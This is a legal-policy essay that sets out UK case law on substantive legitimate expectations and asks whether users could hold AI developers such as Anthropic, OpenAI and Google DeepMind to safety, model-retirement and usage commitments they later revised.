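# Can users hold an AI developer to its published safety commitments? The doctrine of substantive legitimate expectations applied to revised pledges

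## When UK law holds a public body to its promise

Legitimate expectation is a UK public law doctrine under which a court can protect a person's expectation that a public body will keep a promise or continue a regular practice. Judges developed it in disputes involving tax inspectors, prison authorities, hospitals and immigration officials, where the recurring question was when a public body may depart from a promise.

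AI developers now publish promises about how they will test their most capable models for severe risks, how long a model will stay available, and what customers may use it for. Some developers have later revised these promises. A person or business that relied on the earlier version may feel much as a patient does when a health authority withdraws an assurance. But a developer is a private company, and the doctrine exists to control public power. No court or commentator appears to have applied it to an AI developer. Whether users could have a comparable claim, in law or as a matter of fair dealing, depends on what the doctrine requires of a public body and why.

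In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge does not retake the decision on its merits. If the claimant wins, the court usually quashes the decision and leaves the body to decide again.

A claimant in judicial review may rely on a procedural or a substantive expectation. A procedural expectation is that a fair process, such as notice, a hearing or consultation, will come before a decision. A substantive expectation is that the claimant will receive an actual benefit, such as keeping a home. Judges had little difficulty enforcing procedural expectations, because a department that is made to consult as it promised can still reach whatever conclusion it likes. An order to deliver the benefit removes that freedom, and how far English judges could enforce substantive expectations was controversial until the end of the 1990s.

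### The "home for life"

The Court of Appeal settled the point in *Coughlan* in 1999. The Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* gives the facts. A road accident left Miss Coughlan very severely disabled, and she lived for a time at Newcourt Hospital. When the health authority wanted to close Newcourt, it moved her and seven other patients to Mardon House and assured them that this would be their "home for life". In 1998, according to a law report in The Independent, the authority decided for financial reasons to close Mardon House as well and to pass her care to the local authority. She sought judicial review, and the first judge found that the authority had made the patients a clear promise.

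When the authority appealed, both sides accepted that the authority could break its promise only if an overriding public interest required it, and that the authority had to judge first whether such an interest existed. They disagreed about how closely a court should then examine that judgment.

In *Coughlan*, Lord Woolf, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, sorted the cases into three categories. Twenty years later, the UK Supreme Court quoted the passage in full in *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019) and treated *Coughlan* as the leading authority.

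- **Policy the body must bear in mind.** The body has to consider its earlier policy or statement before it changes course, but it may give that policy whatever weight it thinks right. A court will interfere only on *Wednesbury* grounds, meaning that no reasonable authority could have decided as this one did. Lord Woolf put changes to the rules on early release of prisoners in this category.
- **Promised procedure.** The court will insist on the consultation or hearing unless there is an overriding reason to resile, that is, to go back on the promise. The court judges for itself whether the reason is good enough.
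- **Promised benefit.** Where a lawful promise or practice has led someone to expect a substantive benefit, the court decides whether disappointing that person would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. It weighs fairness against whatever overriding interest the body puts forward.

Miss Coughlan's case fell under the last heading. The promise mattered greatly to her, the authority had made it to only a handful of people, and keeping it would mainly cost the authority money. The court found no overriding public interest. It accepted that a health authority may change its policy, and said it would pay "the closest attention" to the authority's own assessment. But this authority had weighed the competing interests wrongly, and nobody could tell the court how good the alternative accommodation would be.

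The court declined to say what would have happened if the authority had offered somewhere reasonably equivalent to Mardon House and had then made a properly considered decision to close. The promise of a "home for life" was therefore never absolute, since a good enough substitute might have released the authority from it. The court also accepted the authority's subsidiary point that it did not have to assess every patient's needs before deciding in principle to close.

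Courts have since treated the three categories less rigidly. In *Begbie*, a 1999 education case, Laws LJ (a Court of Appeal judge) wrote that the first and third were not "hermetically sealed", and that the facts and the statutory setting influence how closely a court scrutinises a decision. He thought the key factor in *Coughlan* had been the small number of people who held the promise. Later courts have tended to use a sliding scale like this, though they still quote Lord Woolf's list.

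### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant must first show that the public body made a promise, and the standard is strict. In *MFK Underwriting*, a tax case reported in 1990, Bingham LJ required a statement that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and judges have repeated the phrase ever since. A general expression of hope does not meet this standard. A statement that openly reserves the right to change course is likely to fail too, because the reservation is itself a relevant qualification.

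A public body's conduct can take the place of an express promise. The Court of Appeal held in *R (MP) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2020) that a past practice counts only if it amounts to a promise as clear as an express one would have to be. A department does not commit itself to doing something a certain way merely because it has always done it that way.

A promise can be "devoid of relevant qualification" and still carry a condition, as in *Finucane*. Loyalist gunmen murdered the Belfast solicitor Patrick Finucane in 1989, and evidence later emerged that members of the security forces had colluded with the killers. The British government appointed a retired Canadian judge, Peter Cory, to look into this and several other cases, and promised to hold a public inquiry in any case where he recommended one. He recommended one for Mr Finucane in 2004. Ministers argued, faintly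 in Lord Kerr's view, that their statements had been too hedged to bind them. The UK Supreme Court agreed with the courts below that the promise was clear, because its only condition was Judge Cory's recommendation, and that condition had been met. The government still won on this part of the case because the court accepted its policy reasons for choosing a different kind of review. A condition therefore limits what a body has promised, but defeats the claim only if it leaves the body free to choose whether to perform.

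The official who made the statement must have had authority to make it. That authority may be actual, where the body gave the official the power, or apparent, where the body let outsiders reasonably believe the official had it. The *Carltona* principle, under which civil servants act in the name of their minister, gives some help to claimants against central government.

Keeping the promise must also be lawful. Bingham LJ confined his account in *MFK* to cases "involving no breach of statutory duty", and Lord Woolf wrote of a "lawful promise or practice". An official's assurance cannot bind a public body to do the opposite of what Parliament has told it to do.

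Finally, the promise must extend to the claimant. This is easiest to show when the promise was made in a letter to the claimant, and harder when it was made to a group or to everybody. *Begbie* suggests that belonging to a small, defined group helps a claimant a great deal, but a wider audience does not rule out a claim. In *Finucane*, the government had made its promise to Mrs Finucane and also, in Lord Kerr's words, "to the world at large", and she could still rely on it to challenge the government's later decision.

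Lord Dyson gave the standard account of who has to prove what in *Paponette*, a Privy Council appeal from Trinidad and Tobago about the use of a taxi-stand. The claimant has to prove that the authority made the promise and that it was clear. If, to strengthen the case, claimants also say that they acted on the promise and were worse off as a result, they have to prove that too. The burden then passes to the authority, which has to identify the interest that it says justifies breaking the promise and satisfy the court that the interest is weighty enough.

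Lawyers say that the claimant has "prima facie protection" at that halfway point. The court starts by assuming that the body should keep its promise, so a body that offers no justification loses, but a good justification can displace the protection. The burden returns to the claimant if she alleges that the official reasons are a sham or that ministers had fixed the outcome in advance. She needs clear evidence of this, and Mrs Finucane's sincere belief that it had happened to her was not enough.

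### Does the claimant have to have lost something?

Judges have disagreed about whether a claimant in public law must also show "detrimental reliance", which means acting on a promise in a way that leaves one worse off if it is broken. Many people would expect this condition, as promises in private law usually bind because the other side gave something in return or relied on them in this way.

In *United Policyholders* (2016), a Privy Council appeal from Trinidad and Tobago, Lord Carnwath read the trend of modern authority as favouring a narrow version of the *Coughlan* principle. Under that version, a court would hold a public body to its promise only if the body made it to an identifiable person or group, for its own purposes, and the recipients either did something in return or relied on it to their detriment. Even then, the body could depart from the promise if it had good and proportionate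 reasons. His remarks were not part of the reasoning that decided the appeal, and Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, thought it unnecessary for the court to go into the topic.

Three years later the government relied on this passage against Mrs Finucane, arguing that she had not changed her position because of the promised inquiry. Lord Carnwath, who sat in that case too, explained that he had meant the requirement to apply only to promises of a substantive benefit to a defined person or group. Promises about procedure and policy statements to the general public followed their own settled rules. He had drawn the requirement from an analogy with breach of contract and with estoppel, the private-law rule that can stop people going back on a promise that others have relied on. He accepted that even within those limits he might have put the point "too narrowly". He was now inclined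 to prefer Lord Hoffmann's view in *Bancoult*, a case about the exiled Chagos islanders, that reliance is relevant but not essential, though he doubted whether the difference would matter much in practice.

Lord Kerr went further, with the agreement of the three other judges. In his view, reliance bears on whether it is fair for the body to depart from its promise, but is not a precondition of the claim. He reasoned that if the doctrine is founded on good administration, a public body should not be able to drop its undertakings "at whim" merely because the people who received them cannot point to a tangible loss.

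These remarks were not needed for the decision either, as Lord Kerr made explicit. He classed the promised inquiry as procedural, so the question of detriment did not arise, and he left it for a future case "when it is truly in issue". The trial judge had called the same promise substantive. An inquiry is a process, but for a family seeking the truth about a killing it is also the benefit itself, so the line between the two categories is less firm than it sounds. The UK Supreme Court has not ruled on whether reliance is required, and Lord Carnwath noted that Lord Hoffmann had adopted his view in *Bancoult* without hearing argument on it. But the judge who did most to advance the stricter rule has largely withdrawn it, and a claimant who argued today that reliance is optional would have much the stronger case.

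### A narrow doctrine or a broad one

The dispute about reliance reflects a larger choice, which both judges and academic lawyers have addressed. Joanna Bell criticised the *United Policyholders* remarks in the *Cambridge Law Journal* in 2016, and Joe Tomlinson wrote an article about the "narrow approach" in 2017.

On the narrow view, an enforceable expectation resembles a bargain. A known promisee has given or lost something, and the court steps in because breaking the promise would wrong that person in particular. This view is attractive because it keeps judges out of general policy. Deeny J, one of the Northern Ireland judges who heard *Finucane* before it reached London, thought it would be "unconstitutional" for courts to tell a new government that it could not depart from its predecessor's statements, unless a defined group had acted on them to their detriment. He compared that requirement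 to consideration, the thing each side gives in exchange under a contract.

Supporters of the broad view start from the promisor's duties. Laws LJ stated this view most fully in *Nadarajah* (2005), where he based the doctrine on good administration, which he thought requires public bodies to treat people "straightforwardly and consistently". He ranked this standard alongside the right to a fair trial. It covers practices as well as promises, and a body may depart from it only where the law requires it to or where the departure is proportionate, meaning it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than is fair. He treated the size of the group, the clarity of the words and the claimant's losses as "pointers not rules". They affect how easily a body can justify breaking a promise, but none of them rules out a claim at the outset. But even Laws LJ saw a danger of overreach, and in *Bhatt Murphy*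 (2008) he warned that running a policy for a long time does not by itself create a right to have it continue.

Some cases support each view, but recent authority leans towards the broad one. Lord Carnwath himself observed that courts have tended to cut the direct link between public and private law, and quoted Lord Hoffmann's remark that public law should now "stand upon its own two feet".

The broad doctrine would help users of AI models more than the narrow one, but it is harder to apply to a company. Developers address most of their commitments to the public at large, and most readers could not show a specific loss if those commitments changed. The narrow doctrine would stop nearly all such claims at the threshold, while the broad one would let more of them reach the stage where the developer has to give its reasons. But the narrow doctrine has roots in private law, and it is fairly easy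 to imagine it applying between a company and its customers. The broad doctrine rests on a duty of good administration that public bodies owe to the public, and it is much less clear that a company owes anyone such a duty.

### A recent case, step by step

The clearest modern analysis of the doctrine is in an asylum case, the Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of HI) v Secretary of State* (2026). Two judges handed down the decision in September 2025, and the tribunal later published it as a reported decision. HI, whose name the tribunal withheld, is a Palestinian citizen of Israel who has lived in Britain almost all his life. He claimed asylum in 2019, the Home Office refused him in 2022, and he appealed. A tribunal scheduled his appeal hearing for 12 March 2024.

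The day before that hearing, a senior caseworker and a presenting officer (the official who argues the Home Office's side in such appeals) reviewed the file and concluded that HI would probably win. The presenting officer emailed the tribunal and HI's solicitors to say that the Home Secretary wished to grant him refugee status and was withdrawing the refusal. The Home Office repeated this in a letter and in a telephone call to the solicitors, and HI did not pursue the appeal. In April the Home Office's head of asylum policy called his claim "very weak" in an internal email, and in May the department refused him again without mentioning what it had told him in March. After HI applied for judicial review, the department withdrew that refusal and issued another in September, with the same reasoning and ten extra paragraphs explaining why it was reversing the position it had taken in March.

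*R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a commentary by Maggs and Talbot, sets out the four steps that the tribunal drew from earlier authorities. Both were pupil barristers at the chambers whose members acted for HI, and they openly criticise the Home Office, but their account of the steps follows the judgment paragraph by paragraph.

**Representation.** HI had to prove a clear and unambiguous statement about a substantive benefit. The Home Office's letter "anticipated" a grant of status, subject to further checks, and said there would be a new decision if the department did not grant it. The Home Office argued that an experienced immigration solicitor would have read this as one official's prediction, since a different department decides asylum claims. The tribunal disagreed because the procedural rules allowed the Home Office to withdraw a refusal either to reconsider it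 or to grant status, and the officials had chosen to grant. The Upper Tribunal held that presenting officers have authority to bind the Home Secretary by what they tell appellants and tribunals during an appeal. Appeals would become unworkable if everyone had to check an officer's powers each time the officer wrote to them. No law or policy reserved the decision to another department, and most of the officials involved had understood in March that it was binding.

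HI also had to prove the terms of the promise, which was to grant refugee status unless criminality and security checks turned up a reason to refuse it. As with Judge Cory's recommendation in *Finucane*, this condition did not weaken the claim. It limited the grounds the Home Office could later rely on, because in established practice those checks do not include reassessing the merits.

**Beneficiary.** A claimant must show that the body made the statement to them directly, that they belong to a class entitled to rely on it, or that their reliance was otherwise reasonable. HI was the only person concerned and the statements were about him, so the tribunal dealt with this point briefly.

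**Fair justification.** The outcome now depended on the Home Office's reasons for going back on its promise. The tribunal gave examples of reasons that might have been enough: a clear and obvious mistake behind the promise, an overriding interest arising from the body's duties, or a change in high policy. Whatever the reason, the court itself must find it fair and proportionate in all the circumstances. The Home Office relied chiefly on mistake, arguing that no reasonable official could have thought HI entitled to asylum. The tribunal found that the March decision was a judgment on complicated evidence, including unchallenged medical evidence, and that it had been reasonably open to the officials who made it. A later official's different opinion of the same material was not a fair justification. The Upper Tribunal also rejected as circular the argument that HI had lost nothing because he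 never deserved asylum.

Maggs and Talbot record that the tribunal considered reliance at this last step, as Lord Kerr had suggested. HI did not need to show reliance to establish his claim, but it mattered when the tribunal weighed fairness. He had given up a hearing that he would very likely have won, since the Home Office's representative had instructions to concede, and that loss counted heavily against the department. It also counted heavily against the department that the promise concerned one man and that no wider policy had changed.

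The tribunal ordered the Home Secretary to grant HI refugee status. On 16 December 2025 Lady Justice Andrews refused the Home Office permission to appeal and described the tribunal's findings on the expectation as "unassailable". Her reasons also give grounds for caution about applying the case more widely. The Home Office had objected that a court cannot award refugee status as compensation for unfair treatment, since status belongs only to people who meet the legal definition of a refugee. She answered that the tribunal had not done so. The Home Secretary's officials had already decided that HI met the definition, and the tribunal gave effect to their decision.

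## What developers promised and what they later changed

The Home Office made its promise to HI in correspondence about his own case, whereas AI developers mostly make theirs in public policies, which often include a clause on how the company may change them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised its main safety policy eight times in under three years. It keeps the old versions online, so readers can trace the changes.

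### Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

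In that first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed its models of the time, such as Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required tighter security against theft of the model and stronger safeguards against misuse.

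Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling", or delay the release of new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. "Scaling" covered any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. "Implies" makes the pledge sound like a side effect of the scheme, as does the statement in Anthropic's launch announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". But elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic directly promised to pause training before a model's capabilities exceeded the security measures in place.

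The policy also had a procedure for pausing training. Anthropic would test a model for the next level's dangerous capabilities each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. (Effective compute is a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method.) The tests had a sixfold safety buffer so that they would trigger early. If a test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would stay suspended until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

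Anthropic wrote that it wanted the document to set "clear expectations and accountability". It repeated the pledge in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's work on AI safety. There it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

The 2023 text included qualifications. Anthropic expected the framework to "evolve over time", mostly through incremental updates. It said the commitments mainly concerned its testing and development of future models and did not alter current uses of Claude. It foresaw a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case to the public as far as possible.

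### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Its opening lines restated the company's 2023 pledge without describing it as implied, saying that Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The company changed many of the procedures behind that pledge. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, and dropped the numerical safety buffer. A model's ability to replicate itself now triggered further evaluation and faster preparation, rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

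At the same time, the company disclosed several failures to follow the first version exactly. According to the policy's public update log (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. But the new version relaxed two of the requirements Anthropic had missed, the testing interval and the buffer.

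The exception for emergencies also grew. A year before the change, Anthropic had expected to loosen its commitment only in the face of imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace the change to the second version of the policy, and the wording remains in a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is version 2.2. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

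Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1, on 31 March, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also withdrew the promise to define each new level's tests by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below, a promise the company now thought needlessly complex. Version 2.2, on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

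Version 2.2 still stated the pause rule explicitly. If a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If temporary safeguards could not contain the risk from an existing model, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work.

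### Version 3.0

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic hoped to promote the industry recommendations by example and lobbying, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cited a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone merely lets less careful ones set the pace.

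Many of the old commitments ended up among the recommendations. Williams and Freund list what Anthropic took out of its own obligations:

- the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable;
- the ladder of safety levels above the next threshold, including the ASL-4 standards, which it had never fully defined;
- the commitment to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model;
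- the commitment to produce a full argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

Radiological and nuclear weapons also disappeared from the list of risks, without explanation.

Anthropic replaced the pause with new forms of disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap would set out goals for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic described these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promised to grade its progress publicly. It would "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it had failed to reach it. Its commitment to publish Risk Reports was firmer. It would issue one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal ones that posed significant extra risk, and explain in each why it thought the benefits justified the risks.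 An outside reviewer had to examine a report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and the published version left out information that a safety researcher would need.

Anthropic also kept some conditional promises to delay. One applied if it had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match that model. Anthropic would then hold back development and release until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopted a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic would make "a significant effort" to match it but would not necessarily delay.

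In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped promises about future models but kept the safeguards already in use. It committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what others did, and Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of its existing mitigations.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old promise was, which is disputed. Williams and Freund point out that the competitor exception had made every commitment conditional in principle. But they add that many people had taken the pause commitment as binding, and that Anthropic had given that impression and did nothing to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Some critics say the original commitment was stronger than that phrase suggests.

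### How Anthropic can amend the policy

In its explanation of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had always planned the policy as a "living document". Each version contains an amendment clause, and these clauses have changed less than the commitments around them. Every version of the clause mentions the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

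| Version | Who approves a change | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | The board, after consulting the Trust | Before Anthropic implements it |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Before it takes effect |
| 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) | As in version 2.2 | On or before the day it takes effect |

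None of these clauses gives users a minimum period of notice or a chance to comment. Since version 2.2 at the latest, Anthropic has also promised to record changes from the previous version in a change log. The later versions omit the 2023 emergency clause and its promise to make a public case for loosening, although the competitor exception in version 2.2 required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk.

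### From version 3.1 to the end of 2026

Anthropic made four further revisions by July 2026. They strengthened the policy in some places and loosened it in others.

After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, on 2 April, that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. In the current wording, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment required it to. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust.

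Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February test of whether a model could "significantly help" a capable group make them became whether a model could replace the scarce expert the group would otherwise have to recruit. Version 3.4, on 8 July, guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, though the rest of those staff would still receive lightly redacted copies. It also required Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it had redacted a public report.

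Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic would not count cases where AI tools only kept progress from slowing. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

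On 5 November the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of one section of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose when it did so.

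Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had determined that "we have met this threshold". According to the filing, quoted by Zinner (2026) in the newsletter *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report covered a single model and the prospectus covered where the company's research was heading.

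Under version 2.2, a model able to cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI development would have needed at least security against theft by state-level attackers. Since February, that standard has been only a recommendation to the industry. Reaching the threshold now commits Anthropic to a list of its own projects, including ambitious security research, central logging of its AI development and tougher internal testing, and triggers its promises about competitors. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic has redefined the threshold since version 2.2 and the old competitor exception might have applied. Still, the prospectus shows that within nine months the February rewrite had changed what Anthropic had to do.

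Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The company set the goal with "moderate confidence" and recorded it as complete on 6 October. The Roadmap of 19 October added a plan for a framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

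On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report on an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The pause is narrower than the 2023 pledge, which covered training as well as release, and Anthropic presented it as a choice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

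### Other developers' safety pledges

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's, with comparable room to revise them. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and satisfying itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk.

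Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. From the start, it described the framework as exploratory and expected it to change considerably. In the February 2025 version, it added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In 2025, all three companies' frameworks therefore included a warning that competitors' behaviour might alter the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to be open about the risk if they changed their commitments for this reason.

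Companies can also fall short of a pledge without rewriting it. In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on areas including safety testing and security, and nine more companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 against a detailed rubric, using only each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that secured its models well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the low scores are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises.

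### How long a model stays available

Few ordinary users follow safety frameworks, but many notice when a developer removes a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without advance notice to users, removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, to which some users had become strongly attached. After an outcry, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote on X that GPT-4o was back for all paid users and that if OpenAI ever did retire it, "we will give plenty of notice". Users who campaigned to keep the model have dated this assurance to October 2025, but the first-hand record is Altman's post from August. Altman did not define "plenty" or promise that the model would stay.

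On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving subscribers 15 days' notice. The announcement did not change access through the API, the interface through which other software calls a developer's models. It therefore affected subscribers who talked to GPT-4o in the app, but not businesses that had built products on it through the API.

Anthropic has made more specific promises about retiring models. It promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing each model before retirement about its development and any preferences it has about future models. Keeping the weights means Anthropic could bring a retired model back, but it did not promise users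 access to one.

The early versions of Anthropic's safety policy also promised continuity of service, though this has had much less attention than the pause. In 2023 the company promised to ensure that its partners kept access to their existing tier of models if it ever paused training. It also said it would stop supplying new customers if it discovered that a model already in use was more dangerous than its tests had shown. In a safety emergency of this kind, it would work quickly on the minimum extra safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. It promised those customers "transparency and support" throughout.

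By version 2.2, this assurance had shrunk to a footnote. Anthropic committed there to choosing whichever temporary measure changed the customer's experience least, if the options were equally safe. Those measures included switching customers to a weaker model for particular subjects. Version 3.0 has no equivalent. The change log describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite, so a customer who had relied on the assurance would have had to compare the two texts to learn that it had been removed.

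### Usage policies and terms

A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a developer's models, but it can also reassure people who are not customers. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, while keeping a general rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The change allowed customers more uses and took none away. The people with most reason to care about the old ban were employees, customers who preferred a supplier that stayed out of military work, and anyone a military use might affect.

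Google's pledge on weapons had a similar audience. The company published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. It listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list. Staff who had joined or stayed because of the pledge perhaps had the clearest grounds for saying they had relied on it, but they were not users in the ordinary sense.

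Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on conversations from its consumer products. On 28 August it announced new terms under which it would train on the chats and coding sessions of people on its free, Pro and Max plans unless they opted out. If users allowed this, the company would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had until 28 September to choose, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 8 October. The new terms did not apply to business customers or to those who used the API under commercial terms.

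The new terms did not cover old conversations unless a user reopened them. A user who had shared private information under the earlier rule could therefore keep it out of training by opting out or by not reopening those conversations.

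## The case for holding developers to their published commitments

The companies that revised their pledges are private, so a case for holding them to their published commitments has to start from the reasons judges and scholars have given for the doctrine of legitimate expectations. Some of those reasons rest on the special duties of government and apply only to government, but others rest on power over other people or the trust that a promise invites, and these may extend to a company that has that power or invites that trust.

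UK courts have never settled on a single reason for protecting legitimate expectations, as the legal scholar David Vitale noted in *Reimagining the Trust Conception of Legitimate Expectations* (2025). Judges have mostly cited good administration and the prevention of abuse of power, while some scholars prefer public trust or the promisor's responsibility for what people came to expect.

### Good administration and abuse of power

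Laws LJ argued in *Nadarajah* that good administration requires a public authority to keep its promises unless it has a good reason not to. His premises are that public authorities must deal straightforwardly and consistently with the public, and that an authority that breaks a promise without good reason is neither straightforward nor consistent. The first premise depends on the promisor being a public body, because an authority holds its powers for the public's benefit. A shop that changes its opening hours without explanation has not failed in any duty of administration.

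Lord Woolf's abuse-of-power argument in *Coughlan* looks easier to extend to developers, because neither of its premises is limited to the state. The premises are that anyone with power over others must not abuse it, and that it can be an abuse to lead people to expect an important benefit and then unfairly withhold it. But the judges had in mind legal power, which an authority receives for public purposes, and those purposes help a court tell use from abuse. A company chooses its own purposes, so applying the argument to a developer requires showing that the developer's power over people is similar enough to need a similar limit.

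Both arguments are also vague. Laws LJ admitted that the idea of abuse of power "goes no distance to tell you, case by case, what is lawful". Vitale agrees with critics that fairness and good administration are relevant throughout judicial review, so neither can explain what is special about a broken promise.

### Trust

Christopher Forsyth suggested in 1988 that the doctrine protects trust, and several scholars have since argued the same. In *Legitimate Expectations and the Protection of Trust in Public Officials*, Reynolds (2011) meant the trust of the particular person to whom an official made a representation. Reynolds would presume that a person who received a promise trusted it, but would let the authority rebut this with evidence that the person did not.

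That makes the claimant's state of mind matter more than it seems to in practice. Vitale discusses an objection from Tomlinson's *Do we need a theory of legitimate expectations?* (2020) that people can expect something without trusting that it will happen. Miss Coughlan asked for reassurance about her "home for life", which suggests she had doubts, but those doubts would hardly have weakened her case.

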